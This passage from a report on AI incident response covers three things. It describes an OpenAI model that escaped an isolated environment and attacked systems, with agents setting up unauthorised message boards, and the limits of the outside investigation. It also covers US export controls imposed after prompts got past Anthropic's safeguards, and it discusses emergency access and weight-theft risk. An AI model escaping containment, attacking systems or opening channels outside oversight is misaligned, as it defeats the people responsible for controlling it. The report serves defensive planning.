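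This lockdown can't have delayed detection, because it came afterwards. It may have shortened the time in which someone could accidentally run the model again or an intruder could steal it. It was incomplete at first. OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family on 29 July and shut that down too, so finding every copy took at least six days longer than locking down the known ones.

The lockdown limited what investigators could learn. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could read what the agents had written in July, but they could not rerun the model with one condition changed, such as a solvable task in place of an impossible one, to see whether it still attacked. Anthropic is running similar experiments on the models involved in the incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI could in principle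 have allowed such experiments in an isolated environment, but the model had just escaped from such an environment.

### What the outside investigators could check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later, and Greenblatt (2026) gives the agreed scope as 7 to 13 July.

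The investigators could not check most of the response, whichever starting date is used. The observation in May came before both possible periods, and the alert of 19 July came after them. The June alert and the incident of 5 July fall within the longer period, but the agreement excluded OpenAI's investigation process and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

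OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but did not say whether these included its account of who knew what. The evidence about escalation therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the study does not establish when the researchers learned this.

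The investigators could not access the data on OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask staff for it. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, 16 days after the first began, they received an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen to include every agent that had used the main message board. They revised their findings substantially after each return visit. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and say that the broader data greatly improved the study, which suggests that the narrower initial access had limited what they could find.

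OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the study. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also sees value in narrower studies that establish basic facts sooner.

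Restrictions on AI models also hindered the analysis. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and its cybersecurity filters caused problems until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters. Hugging Face's responders had full access to their own logs but had a similar problem while investigating the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had no such restrictions.

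## Citizenship and clearance rules, and work through intermediaries

A developer can waive its own access limits in an emergency, but not those imposed by the government. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government lifted the restriction after 18 days. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

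### The order and how it ended

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

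Export law applies even to a company's own employees. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick imposed the rule with an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the department notify one company confidentially that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately.

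Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. Its executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by NDTV. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It could presumably have checked its own staff's nationality more easily, because US employers have to verify each new employee's right to work.

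| Date | Customers' access | Access for Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 for general use; Mythos 5 for trusted partners | No export restriction |
| 12 June | Neither model | Neither model without a licence |
| 26 June | Commerce approves Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions | Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Both models |

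Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) was first to report the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the rule on Fable 5 unchanged. For four days, a foreign researcher could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one whose safeguards needed repair. The two share an underlying model, so the researcher could still have studied much of its behaviour.

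According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic committed, in return for the end of the controls, to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious activity involving either model. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. A developer in this position has to plan for losing some of its responders again, perhaps with as little notice as in June.

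### Who counted as foreign

Press accounts disagreed about whether the order applied to permanent residents (green card holders). Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported that Anthropic had to limit access to US nationals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that the directive included the company's "non-citizen employees", and Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* described it similarly. By all three accounts, a permanent resident would have lost access.

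Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* dismissed a rumour that the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, could not use the new models. He holds a green card and was therefore exempt.

The legal texts support IBTimes UK's account. According to a Harvard Law Review essay that discusses the published letter, Lutnick relied on the definition of a foreign person in section 772.1 of the export regulations. Congress used much the same definition in the underlying statute, which is reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a category that includes refugees and people granted asylum. North Dakota State University gives its staff the same reading of the regulations in *What is the definition of a US vs. a foreign person?*.

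Permanent residents could therefore keep working with the models. The order did cover staff on temporary work visas, such as the H-1B for skilled workers, even though they live and work in the United States lawfully. The confusion probably began with the phrase "foreign national", which in ordinary use includes permanent residents. Anthropic used the phrase in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the evening it received the letter.

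An engineer who relied on press reports that weekend could have stopped work unnecessarily. A manager with 90 minutes to comply may also choose the stricter reading, because wrongly choosing the looser one could break the law. Anthropic has not said which definition it applied to its staff in the first hours, or how many people lost access. Albergotti wrote only that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals.

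### What the barred staff could not do

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein warned that export controls might keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained an improved classifier as the fix. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not say whether any barred employees would have worked on the classifier or whether their absence delayed it.

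The possibility was real, because Anthropic had moved staff from several teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on these safeguards. Some of them were probably foreign nationals. But the classifier is separate from the models that Lutnick named, so a barred researcher could probably have continued with much of the work:

- She could write examples of requests that the classifier should block or allow.
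- She could train the classifier on those examples and measure its errors.
- She could study the bypass on an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities.

She could not send the prompts to Fable 5 to see whether they still worked, so a colleague who was a citizen or permanent resident would have had to run that test. This division of work is an inference from Anthropic's description of the classifier and the wording of the order, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

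Many employees still did not know the reason for the order nearly a week after it was given, according to the *New York Times* account relayed by NDTV. Managers had first told some of them that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security vulnerability. Engineers of any nationality need to know what a fault is before they can repair it. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also believed that it had identified and reviewed the report behind the order.

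The administration gives a different account of the days before the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the vulnerability minor. If Sacks is right, the delay before 12 June came from a decision by people who had full access but disagreed with officials about the danger.

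The shutdown also affected responders at other organisations. Mythos 5's users were defending their own systems, and they lost a tool for finding weaknesses when Anthropic switched it off. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, but his account of the objection includes no count of delayed repairs.

The fix may have slowed some engineers. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, so an engineer using Fable 5 to diagnose an outage may get help from a less capable model partway through.

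### A weak test of response speed

Anthropic ended the risk of misuse within hours by switching the models off on the first evening. This completed the mitigation stage of the six-stage model, and the other 17 days went on repair, verification and negotiation. A slow repair prolonged the shutdown but did not leave anyone exposed to the bypass.

The most important comparison is not possible here, because customers were never using either model while some of the engineers responsible for it were barred from access. Both models were off for all customers until 26 June, when Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff in the same letter that allowed Mythos 5 to return. Fable 5 returned only after he had lifted the controls on everyone.

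The 18 days also do not measure how long the fix took. Anthropic spent some of them reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and Semafor describes intense daily talks between the company and officials. The classifier may have been ready well before the letter of 30 June. Calculating the delay caused by missing staff would require both the date the classifier was finished and an estimate of how long the full team would have needed.

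### Losing part of an on-call list

The earlier examples of staff availability give a better idea of what a nationality rule could do to a live service. It can remove exactly the people who answer at night. Suppose a list has 12 experts, of whom eight work in the United States and four work in an office on the other side of the world. As before, each has a 55% chance of answering within 15 minutes by day and a 5% chance at night. During the American night, the chance of reaching at least one of them is:

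1 − 0.95^8 × 0.45^4 = 97%

If a rule removes the four people abroad, the chance falls to 34%. During the American day it stays above 99% with or without the rule, so a company that checked its response times only in office hours would see almost no effect.

Hiring US citizens for the overseas office might not solve the problem. The June order also covered sending the models out of the country, and Commerce treated remote access to a model as an export. A US citizen who logged in from abroad could therefore have needed a licence too.

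A second problem is that the rule may remove every expert on some parts of the system. Suppose a third of a developer's engineers are foreign persons, and each of 50 software components has three experts. If nationality is unrelated to speciality, the chance that a given component loses all three is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, so about two of the 50 would have no expert left. Real teams may be worse off, since people often recruit colleagues from the same university or country, which can concentrate foreign persons on the same component. The company might not notice the gap until one of those components fails.

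Emergency access procedures cannot override a legal bar. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic would have had to apply for a licence through a government website, and that violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. An engineer who let in a barred colleague during an emergency would have to justify it afterwards to the government, which might be less lenient than a security team.

### Which repair tasks the law might cover

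Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was within Commerce's powers, and the answer affects what a barred engineer may do. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, controls on some of its outputs, and controls on any access to the running model. The table applies his distinction to four common repair tasks, but its entries are inferences rather than legal rulings.

| Task for a foreign engineer | Control on weights | Control on dangerous outputs | Control on any access |
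|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a job through a tool that hides the weights | Allowed | Allowed | Uncertain |
| Log in to a machine with readable weights in memory | Needs a licence | Allowed if she sees no such outputs | Needs a licence |
| Send a test prompt to the model | Allowed | Depends on the answer | Needs a licence |
| Read a log that contains the model's answers | Allowed | Depends on the answers | Uncertain |

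A control on access to model weights has the firmest legal basis. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model. This control would stop an engineer from opening a checkpoint, but she could still investigate bad answers by sending prompts.

The case for controlling all access is weaker. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have also proposed a law extending the department's authority to remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June,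 arguing in part that it exceeded the statute.

Commerce's likely defence, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, is that access could amount to a slow release of a model's abilities through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because Commerce does not treat potential access to technology as a release. Distillation is also a poor reason to keep out a repair engineer who sends a few dozen test prompts, and a limit on the number of requests would address the risk more directly.

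Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the order, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need a licence for that work, whether they are in the United States or abroad. On a narrower reading, Commerce was concerned only with these models' ability to support cyberattacks. Because a company cannot safely settle the question during an outage, its lawyers would need to decide beforehand which repair tools foreign staff may use. Otherwise, the on-call engineer will have to wait for legal advice.

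### Working through an authorised colleague

An intermediary can run commands for an expert who is not allowed to use the model, though relaying them quadrupled the diagnosis time in the earlier example. A nationality rule adds more delay, because the intermediary has to decide whether she is allowed to tell the expert what she sees.

Most of what the intermediary reads out during a repair is probably harmless. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 Commerce Department rule explaining that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, because it may not reveal the underlying technology. By that reasoning, she could read out an error message or a chip's temperature, but not the model's source code, and perhaps not an answer in which the model explains how to attack a power grid. A log can contain all of these within a few lines. Software that removes the model's answers from logs would let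 her share the rest without judging each line, as long as the fault is in the machines and the answers are not needed to find it.

The intermediary also needs enough skill to judge what the expert asks her to do. For example, if the expert dictates a command that compresses a directory and copies it to another server, he could be taking a routine step to preserve evidence or stealing a checkpoint. An intermediary who can't tell which slows the repair without preventing the theft. A skilled intermediary could recognize the theft, and might also notice mistakes such as the wrong server in a command. But people with that skill are scarce, and a developer may prefer to have them make the repairs directly.

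A developer can reduce the number of exchanges by having the expert write a diagnostic script and a qualified colleague review it before any incident. The intermediary then runs a script she already knows to be safe, but this works only for familiar faults.

It is unclear whether Anthropic used intermediaries in June. It needed them less than it would have during an outage, because the models were off for customers.

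### Models on classified networks

Governments also run AI models on classified networks, where staff need a security clearance as well as a place on the access list. The US government grants clearances almost exclusively to citizens. A permanent resident whom the June order exempted therefore usually could not work on a copy of the same model inside a classified network, even if she had helped train it.

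A dispute between an AI developer and its customer can separate a model from the people who understand it, even if those people hold clearances, because the customer may no longer want them there. In March 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems. That same month, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and, according to Kahn, required the military to stop using its models. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

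When the expert cannot enter the secure site, the developer can try to reproduce the fault outside it. Uncleared engineers can run the same model and software on an ordinary machine and test them with invented prompts. They could then send back a fix for cleared staff to install.

Engineers outside the network cannot reproduce a fault that depends on something found only inside it, such as an unusual document or a particular combination of requests. Cleared staff would have to describe the fault to them without revealing any document that caused it. If someone had kept the previous version inside the network, cleared staff could instead undo the latest update to restore service and look for the cause later.

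### Vetting staff by risk

A nationality rule treats all foreign staff alike, whether or not they handle model weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government publish a framework for vetting foreign staff according to risk. Sensitive roles include those with access to unreleased models, weights, source code or pre-release tests. An engineer testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may see controlled information in its answers, even if the model itself is not controlled.

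The government had sent mixed signals. A week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by helping to vet personnel. But officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models altogether, according to a report in The Information cited by the article. Industry objections kept that idea out of the June executive order on AI.

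The main advantage of vetting for incident response is that it happens in advance. It takes the company and the government weeks or months, but the engineer can then log in when an alert comes. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also named vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as a priority, although they did not rank it in their top ten for importance.

Vetting alone would not have helped in June, however, because a vetted foreign engineer would still have needed a licence. The proposal works only if passing the checks brings permission to use the models. Lutnick's letter of 26 June is a crude precedent. He exempted all of Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and the published wording includes no check on any individual. In two weeks, the government went from barring every foreign employee to admitting them all. With a published framework, it could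 have chosen a middle option, such as letting people who maintain the safeguards keep their access.

Vetting can also miss thieves and flag honest people. Suppose one in 1,000 employees would steal a model's weights, and vetting catches 90% of such people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 employees, it would flag about 50 innocent people and probably the one thief. If the company removed everyone flagged, it would lose about 50 honest employees to stop one thief. That might be worthwhile for the few roles that can copy checkpoints, where the loss could run to billions of dollars, but it would not be for people who restart jobs through a restricted tool.

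Supporters of a stricter rule could reply that vetting misses some of the guilty, and that a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives after she passes. A citizenship rule reduces the risk of such threats, since the people it removes are more likely to have family within that government's reach. But it doesn't remove citizens whom an adversary has bribed or deceived, or citizens who also have relatives abroad. Periodic checks and approval by a second person apply to all of them.

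Recruitment is the strongest practical concern. Rozenshtein expects that barring foreign staff would make it very difficult for US developers to get the talent they need. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Kahn quotes, thought the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. Risk-based vetting should deter fewer people than a bar, but researchers who may wait months for approval, or lose it when relations between two countries worsen, have a reason to take jobs elsewhere, and those who leave permanently will be unavailable for later incidents.

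Giving the government a say in who passes vetting also gives it leverage over a company it may be in dispute with. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June letter arrived. By delaying vetting, an agency could leave a developer short of responders without issuing an order. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would make this harder.

They would not protect a developer from sudden policy changes. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". A developer that depends on foreign specialists would therefore still need, for each critical component, at least one person whose access does not depend on a licence and who regularly practises repairing it.

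## Outages that locked engineers out, and emergency access

A fault can lock out engineers who have every permission they need if it also breaks the system that grants access. OpenAI, Facebook and Google have each described an outage of this kind. At Facebook and Google, security measures slowed the repair further.

### OpenAI, December 2024

OpenAI runs its services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across groups of machines called clusters. Engineers manage each cluster through its control plane, while the other machines run the programs, such as models. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI deployed a monitoring service that had shown no problems in a test cluster. The service's settings made every machine send requests to the control plane, and each request took more computation to answer in a larger cluster. If that computation grew in proportion to cluster size, a cluster with ten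 times as many machines put a hundred times the load on its control plane.

According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers received an alert at 3:13 p.m. and had traced the problem to a new service by 3:16, just as customers began to notice. They could remove the service only through the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. They got the first cluster working 80 minutes after finding the cause and recovered all of them after 4 hours and 22 minutes.

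The engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the control planes so that fewer requests arrived, and gave the control planes more computing power. They eventually regained enough control to remove the service. Recovery then took longer because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time.

OpenAI blames a "locked out effect" for the slow repair but doesn't report that anyone lacked permission. Skipping an approval would not have helped, because the control planes could hardly process anyone's requests. OpenAI later promised "break-glass" access, meaning a way to reach the control plane that works under any load.

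### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance at Facebook, a command meant to check the capacity of the company's main network disconnected all its data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its sites, then withdrew from the internet, as designed, because they could not reach a data centre. This made Facebook impossible to find and broke many of the tools its engineers used to investigate outages.

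During the Facebook outage of 4 October 2021, engineers could not log in over the normal network or the separate backup network, so the company sent people to the data centres. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) explains that the buildings are hard to enter and that the routers inside are hard to modify even for someone standing next to them. These protections are deliberate, but they made the repair take longer. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, adds that employees could not get into their offices or use a security login that ran on Facebook itself.

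Facebook's outage began at about 15:39 UTC, according to a network-monitoring company cited by Communications of the ACM. Rappler quotes the internet company Cloudflare as saying Facebook was reconnected at 21:28, nearly six hours later. Data Center Dynamics calls it a seven-hour outage, perhaps because services took longer to return fully. Facebook doesn't say how much of this time its engineers spent travelling, getting through security or working on the routers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the security measures delayed the recovery.

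Santosh Janardhan, the vice-president who wrote the account, thinks better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. He gives no figures for the security benefit or the delay.

### Google, September 2012

Google's password manager let employees share passwords for outside services. On 27 September 2012, the transport team told thousands of employees that the wifi password on the company buses had changed. So many looked it up that the password manager failed, and its backup failed in the same way. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, write that the on-call engineer had never dealt with such a failure, because the service had run for five years without an outage.

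Restarting Google's password manager required a smart card, which the company kept in safes at several offices. Engineers in Australia could not open their safe because its combination was stored in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination to the safe there, but the card he retrieved produced an error message. The Australians then drilled their safe open, which took an hour, and their cards produced the same error. The team took another hour to realise that the cards were in the wrong way round, because the card reader had still shown a green light.

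The California card would presumably have worked if someone had turned it over, so the team lost at least two hours after it had what it needed. More practice would have saved that time without changing who could open the safes.

### Deliberate limits and shared dependencies

Two things delayed engineers in these outages. The first was a deliberate limit, which keeps people out until they meet a condition, such as passing a guard or producing a card. The second was a shared dependency, which means the access system relies on the same thing that has failed.

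| Outage | Shared dependency | Deliberate limit | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Removing the faulty service required the overloaded control plane | None reported | 80 minutes from finding the cause to the first recovery |
| Facebook, 2021 | Remote login and internal tools required the failed network | Building security; routers that are hard to modify | Nearly six hours in all, with no breakdown |
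| Google, 2012 | One safe's combination was in the failed password manager | Restarting required a smart card from a safe | At least two hours, mostly from lack of practice |

When engineers are locked out because their access depends on a system that has failed, no one can let them in by granting an exception, as a manager could with a deliberate restriction. Adding people to the access list doesn't help either, because they would need the same failed system to get in.

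OpenAI's outage is the closest match to a closed AI partition, because a developer may well run the partition on the same kind of cluster software. A partition can also add its own dependencies. At Google Cloud, an employee who needs privileged access has to use a trusted device and a physical security key, and software checks the stated reason against a record such as a support ticket. Some tools also require a colleague's approval, and some customers require that they approve access themselves. If access depends on five such steps that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, at least one is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. A fault that breaks several steps at once is more dangerous, because it may also be the fault the engineer needs to repair.

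Facebook's experience applies mainly to partitions that nobody can reach remotely, such as the isolated network RAND describes. A developer with one such site can keep authorised staff near it, which is harder for a company with many data centres.

The kind of lockout Google had would recur in a partition that encrypts its model weights and keeps the key offline. After a power failure, the servers would be unable to load the model until someone fetched the key, and staff would need to be able to read any instructions for fetching it while the partition was down.

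### How emergency access should work

Emergency access lets engineers bypass the wait that a deliberate limit causes. It also helps when normal access depends on the system that has failed, but only if the emergency route doesn't depend on that system too. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of the same Google book, recommends restricting emergency access to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. For an AI partition, these would be the on-call engineers, including those who could not normally make the necessary change alone.

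For Google systems that ignore network location and check only the person and device, Barrett and colleagues would allow the override only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. In an outage described in Google's *Emergency Response*, a configuration change made systems across the company crash and restart repeatedly. Some on-call staff thought the office network had failed, and engineers moved to panic rooms, which gave them backup access to the live systems. But the outage ended because the engineer who had made the change happened to be watching staff messages and undid it within five minutes.

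Emergency access must not rely on the services it replaces. Google Cloud advises customers to create emergency users for when their normal login service fails. These users have the highest administrator privileges, which helps when repairing an unknown fault but is far too broad for a partition that holds weights. A developer could create narrower accounts for that partition, with credentials that work even if the company's main login service is down. To find hidden dependencies, Google (2024) recommends listing all the hardware, software and settings needed to restart critical systems from nothing, then testing the restart in small stages.

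An override can permit one operation, such as returning to the previous release, or open an unrestricted session on a machine. Barrett and colleagues prefer narrow tools but accept that nobody can write one for every emergency. For unusual repairs, they suggest working through a closely monitored intermediate machine that can reach only the relevant servers, with a colleague approving each command. This still requires a second person to be available, so it helps when the usual approver is missing but another engineer is on call.

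Responders also lose time when the system denies them access without giving a reason. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving trusted employees a reference code with each refusal, which they can use to request temporary access. More privileged staff could also see which group they need to join. But an intruder could learn about the access rules from these messages, so strangers should see only that they were denied access.

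A useful log records who acted, what they did and why. An entry such as "Returned the service to version 41 for incident 306" is more useful to a reviewer than a note that someone opened a session for 20 minutes. If the reason is an incident number, software can check that the incident exists and involves the system the responder accessed. Full recordings of open sessions are hard to review, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a skilled insider can evade many of them. Companies therefore have another reason to offer narrow tools for the repairs they can foresee.

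At Google, teams usually review their own overrides, for example at a weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work, so they can notice when someone keeps opening a system she doesn't need. A central security team looks separately for intruders, because an attacker who moves between teams may do only one or two odd things in each. An AI developer with a small partition needs both kinds of review, since the few people on the partition's access list may be close friends. If a team uses the override for the same repair every week, the developer should build an ordinary tool for that repair.

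Emergency access also needs rehearsal. In one exercise, Google blocked access to one database out of a hundred, and important services failed within minutes. Engineers could not reverse the permissions change because nobody had tested that procedure. They restored access within an hour by another method they had tested. At Facebook, regular drills had taught engineers how to bring data centres back without a dangerous surge in power. But the company had never rehearsed the loss of its whole main network, which cut off both of its remote access routes.

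### An unsafe model at 3 a.m.

Suppose a developer has released a new version of a model. At 3:00 a.m., monitoring software alerts the on-call engineer that the model is answering questions about biological weapons that the previous version refused to answer. She confirms the problem with test prompts by 3:10. Returning to the previous version takes ten minutes but needs approval, and the only approver has turned off his phone until 7:00.

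The service receives 120,000 requests an hour and gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000, or 12 an hour. An hour without the service costs $200,000, as in the earlier example. All these figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Unsafe version stops | Dangerous answers after the alert | Time without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 7:10 | 50 | None |
| Emergency access to the previous version | 3:20 | 4 | None |
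| Power to stop the model, but not to change versions | 3:11 | 2 | About 4 hours, costing $800,000 |

Under ordinary approval, the engineer understands the problem by 3:10 but cannot act for almost four hours. With emergency access, she enters the incident number and chooses from a list of earlier versions that the developer has already approved, without seeing the weights.

The previous version may have problems too. Joyner, McCune and colleagues point out in *Design for Recovery* that undoing a release can bring back security holes that the release had closed. If the developer released the new version to fix a jailbreak, returning to the old one might solve the current problem but would let the jailbreak work again. Someone therefore has to remove flawed versions from the emergency list as soon as the developer learns of the flaw. If no safe version remains, the engineer should stop the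 model and accept the loss of service.

The developer could also have avoided the emergency by naming a second approver on another continent. Barrett and colleagues note that a second person's approval can itself serve as an emergency route for unusual actions. But it adds little protection if the approver isn't free to refuse, as when a senior engineer phones a junior colleague at 3 a.m. and demands a yes. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer such requests to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of them.

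### The risk that the override adds

If the emergency override gave access to checkpoint storage, an intruder with the on-call engineer's stolen credentials and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. An alert would help only if someone on the security team saw it and cut off access within that time.

The usual safeguard is to limit what emergency access allows, which is the most effective protection because it works even when nobody is monitoring. If an override can only switch users between approved model versions, an intruder could disrupt service by moving users to an older model, but this would not expose the weights. Requiring the responder to be in a secure room protects against a remote thief but slows the response of an engineer who is at home. Reviewing emergency access afterward deters some employees but, like the audits in Zhao and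 Johnson's model, does little to stop a theft of weights.

RAND opposes bypassing two-person approval of security-relevant code. That is compatible with letting one engineer restore an earlier version in an emergency, if two people approved that version before its release, because doing so puts no unreviewed code into service. An emergency edit would introduce unreviewed code, so it should still need a second person.

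On an AI partition, it seems reasonable to let one responder acting alone stop a model, return to an approved version, or read machine logs that contain no user data. Restrictions on copying weights should have no emergency exemption, even if this occasionally prolongs a difficult repair.

### Stopping a system and changing it

Responders can often stop the harm long before they know how to repair the damage. In another case in *Emergency Response*, a bug in Google's automation sent machines at small sites around the world for disk wiping. The on-call engineers disabled their team's automation without waiting to find the bug, and within an hour they had moved all user traffic to larger sites. The repair involved specialists from several teams. Responders rebuilt the first site within three hours and most of the others within three days, and expected the last machines to take another month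 or two.

A stop control that can only refuse new requests or pause a training run doesn't expose the model's weights or change its code, so a developer can share it far more widely than access to read or change the model. The control should be a separate tool, like the one OpenAI is building, because ordinary administrator access lets people do much more than stop a system. Barrett and colleagues rate administrator access as high risk even on systems that hold only public data, because it can let someone reduce logging or reconfigure a service.

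If more people can stop systems, some will also do so by mistake, and one resentful employee could take the whole service down. A developer could let any on-call engineer stop one model or one run but require two people to agree before stopping everything. Automatic stops need similar limits. Facebook's DNS servers were still working when they withdrew from the internet, and because each followed the same rule, they all withdrew together.

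A stop control can also fail for the same reason as the system it controls. During OpenAI's outage, an order to stop a program would have had to go through the overloaded control plane. A developer could instead place the control on the machines that pass users' requests into the partition, which would cut off users even if nobody could log in. That would not stop a training run or an AI agent already working inside, so those need a separate control, such as one that cuts the machines' network connection or power.

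Stopping early also matters for faulty releases. OpenAI's monitoring service kept rolling out to new clusters until 3:20 p.m., seven minutes after the first alert and four minutes after engineers found the cause. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone tried to halt the rollout. Halting it at 3:16 would not have fixed the clusters that already had the service, but it might have prevented failures in any that did not.

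Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping, because a mistaken restart can resume the harm, as it did when OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July 2026. An engineer who is allowed to stop a model without approval should therefore need a second person's approval to put the same version back into service.

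## How staff work around access limits

Emergency access protects a system only if staff reserve it for emergencies. In one group of Norwegian hospitals, staff overrode the normal access rules for about one in six of the patient records they opened. No AI developer appears to have published a comparable count, so hospital data is some of the best evidence of what people do when access limits get in the way of urgent work.

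### Overrides that became routine

Norwegian hospitals mostly grant access by role, so a nurse on a heart ward can open the records of patients on that ward. But a patient's diagnosis may change, another department may take over, and a doctor who treated her last month may get a call about her. The hospitals therefore let clinicians override the rules in two ways. With self-authorisation, a clinician picks a reason from a list and the record opens. Emergency access covers more records and usually has extra safeguards, such as requiring the clinician to retype a password.

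Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's record system and found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reports that in a Norwegian study, probably this one, about 45% of users had authorised their own access and opened about half of some 100,000 patient records that way.

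Rostad later counted overrides at eight hospitals in central Norway. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to patient records, reports the totals for one month:

| Override | Uses | Share of record views |
|---|---|---|
| Self-authorisation | 54,096 | 17% |
| Emergency access | 67 | 0.02% |

Staff had little need for emergency access because they had an easier override, which they used about 800 times as often. A manager who looked only at the 67 emergencies would have wrongly concluded that the access rules suited the work very well. (The thesis gives a figure of 0.07% for emergency access, but that doesn't fit its other numbers.)

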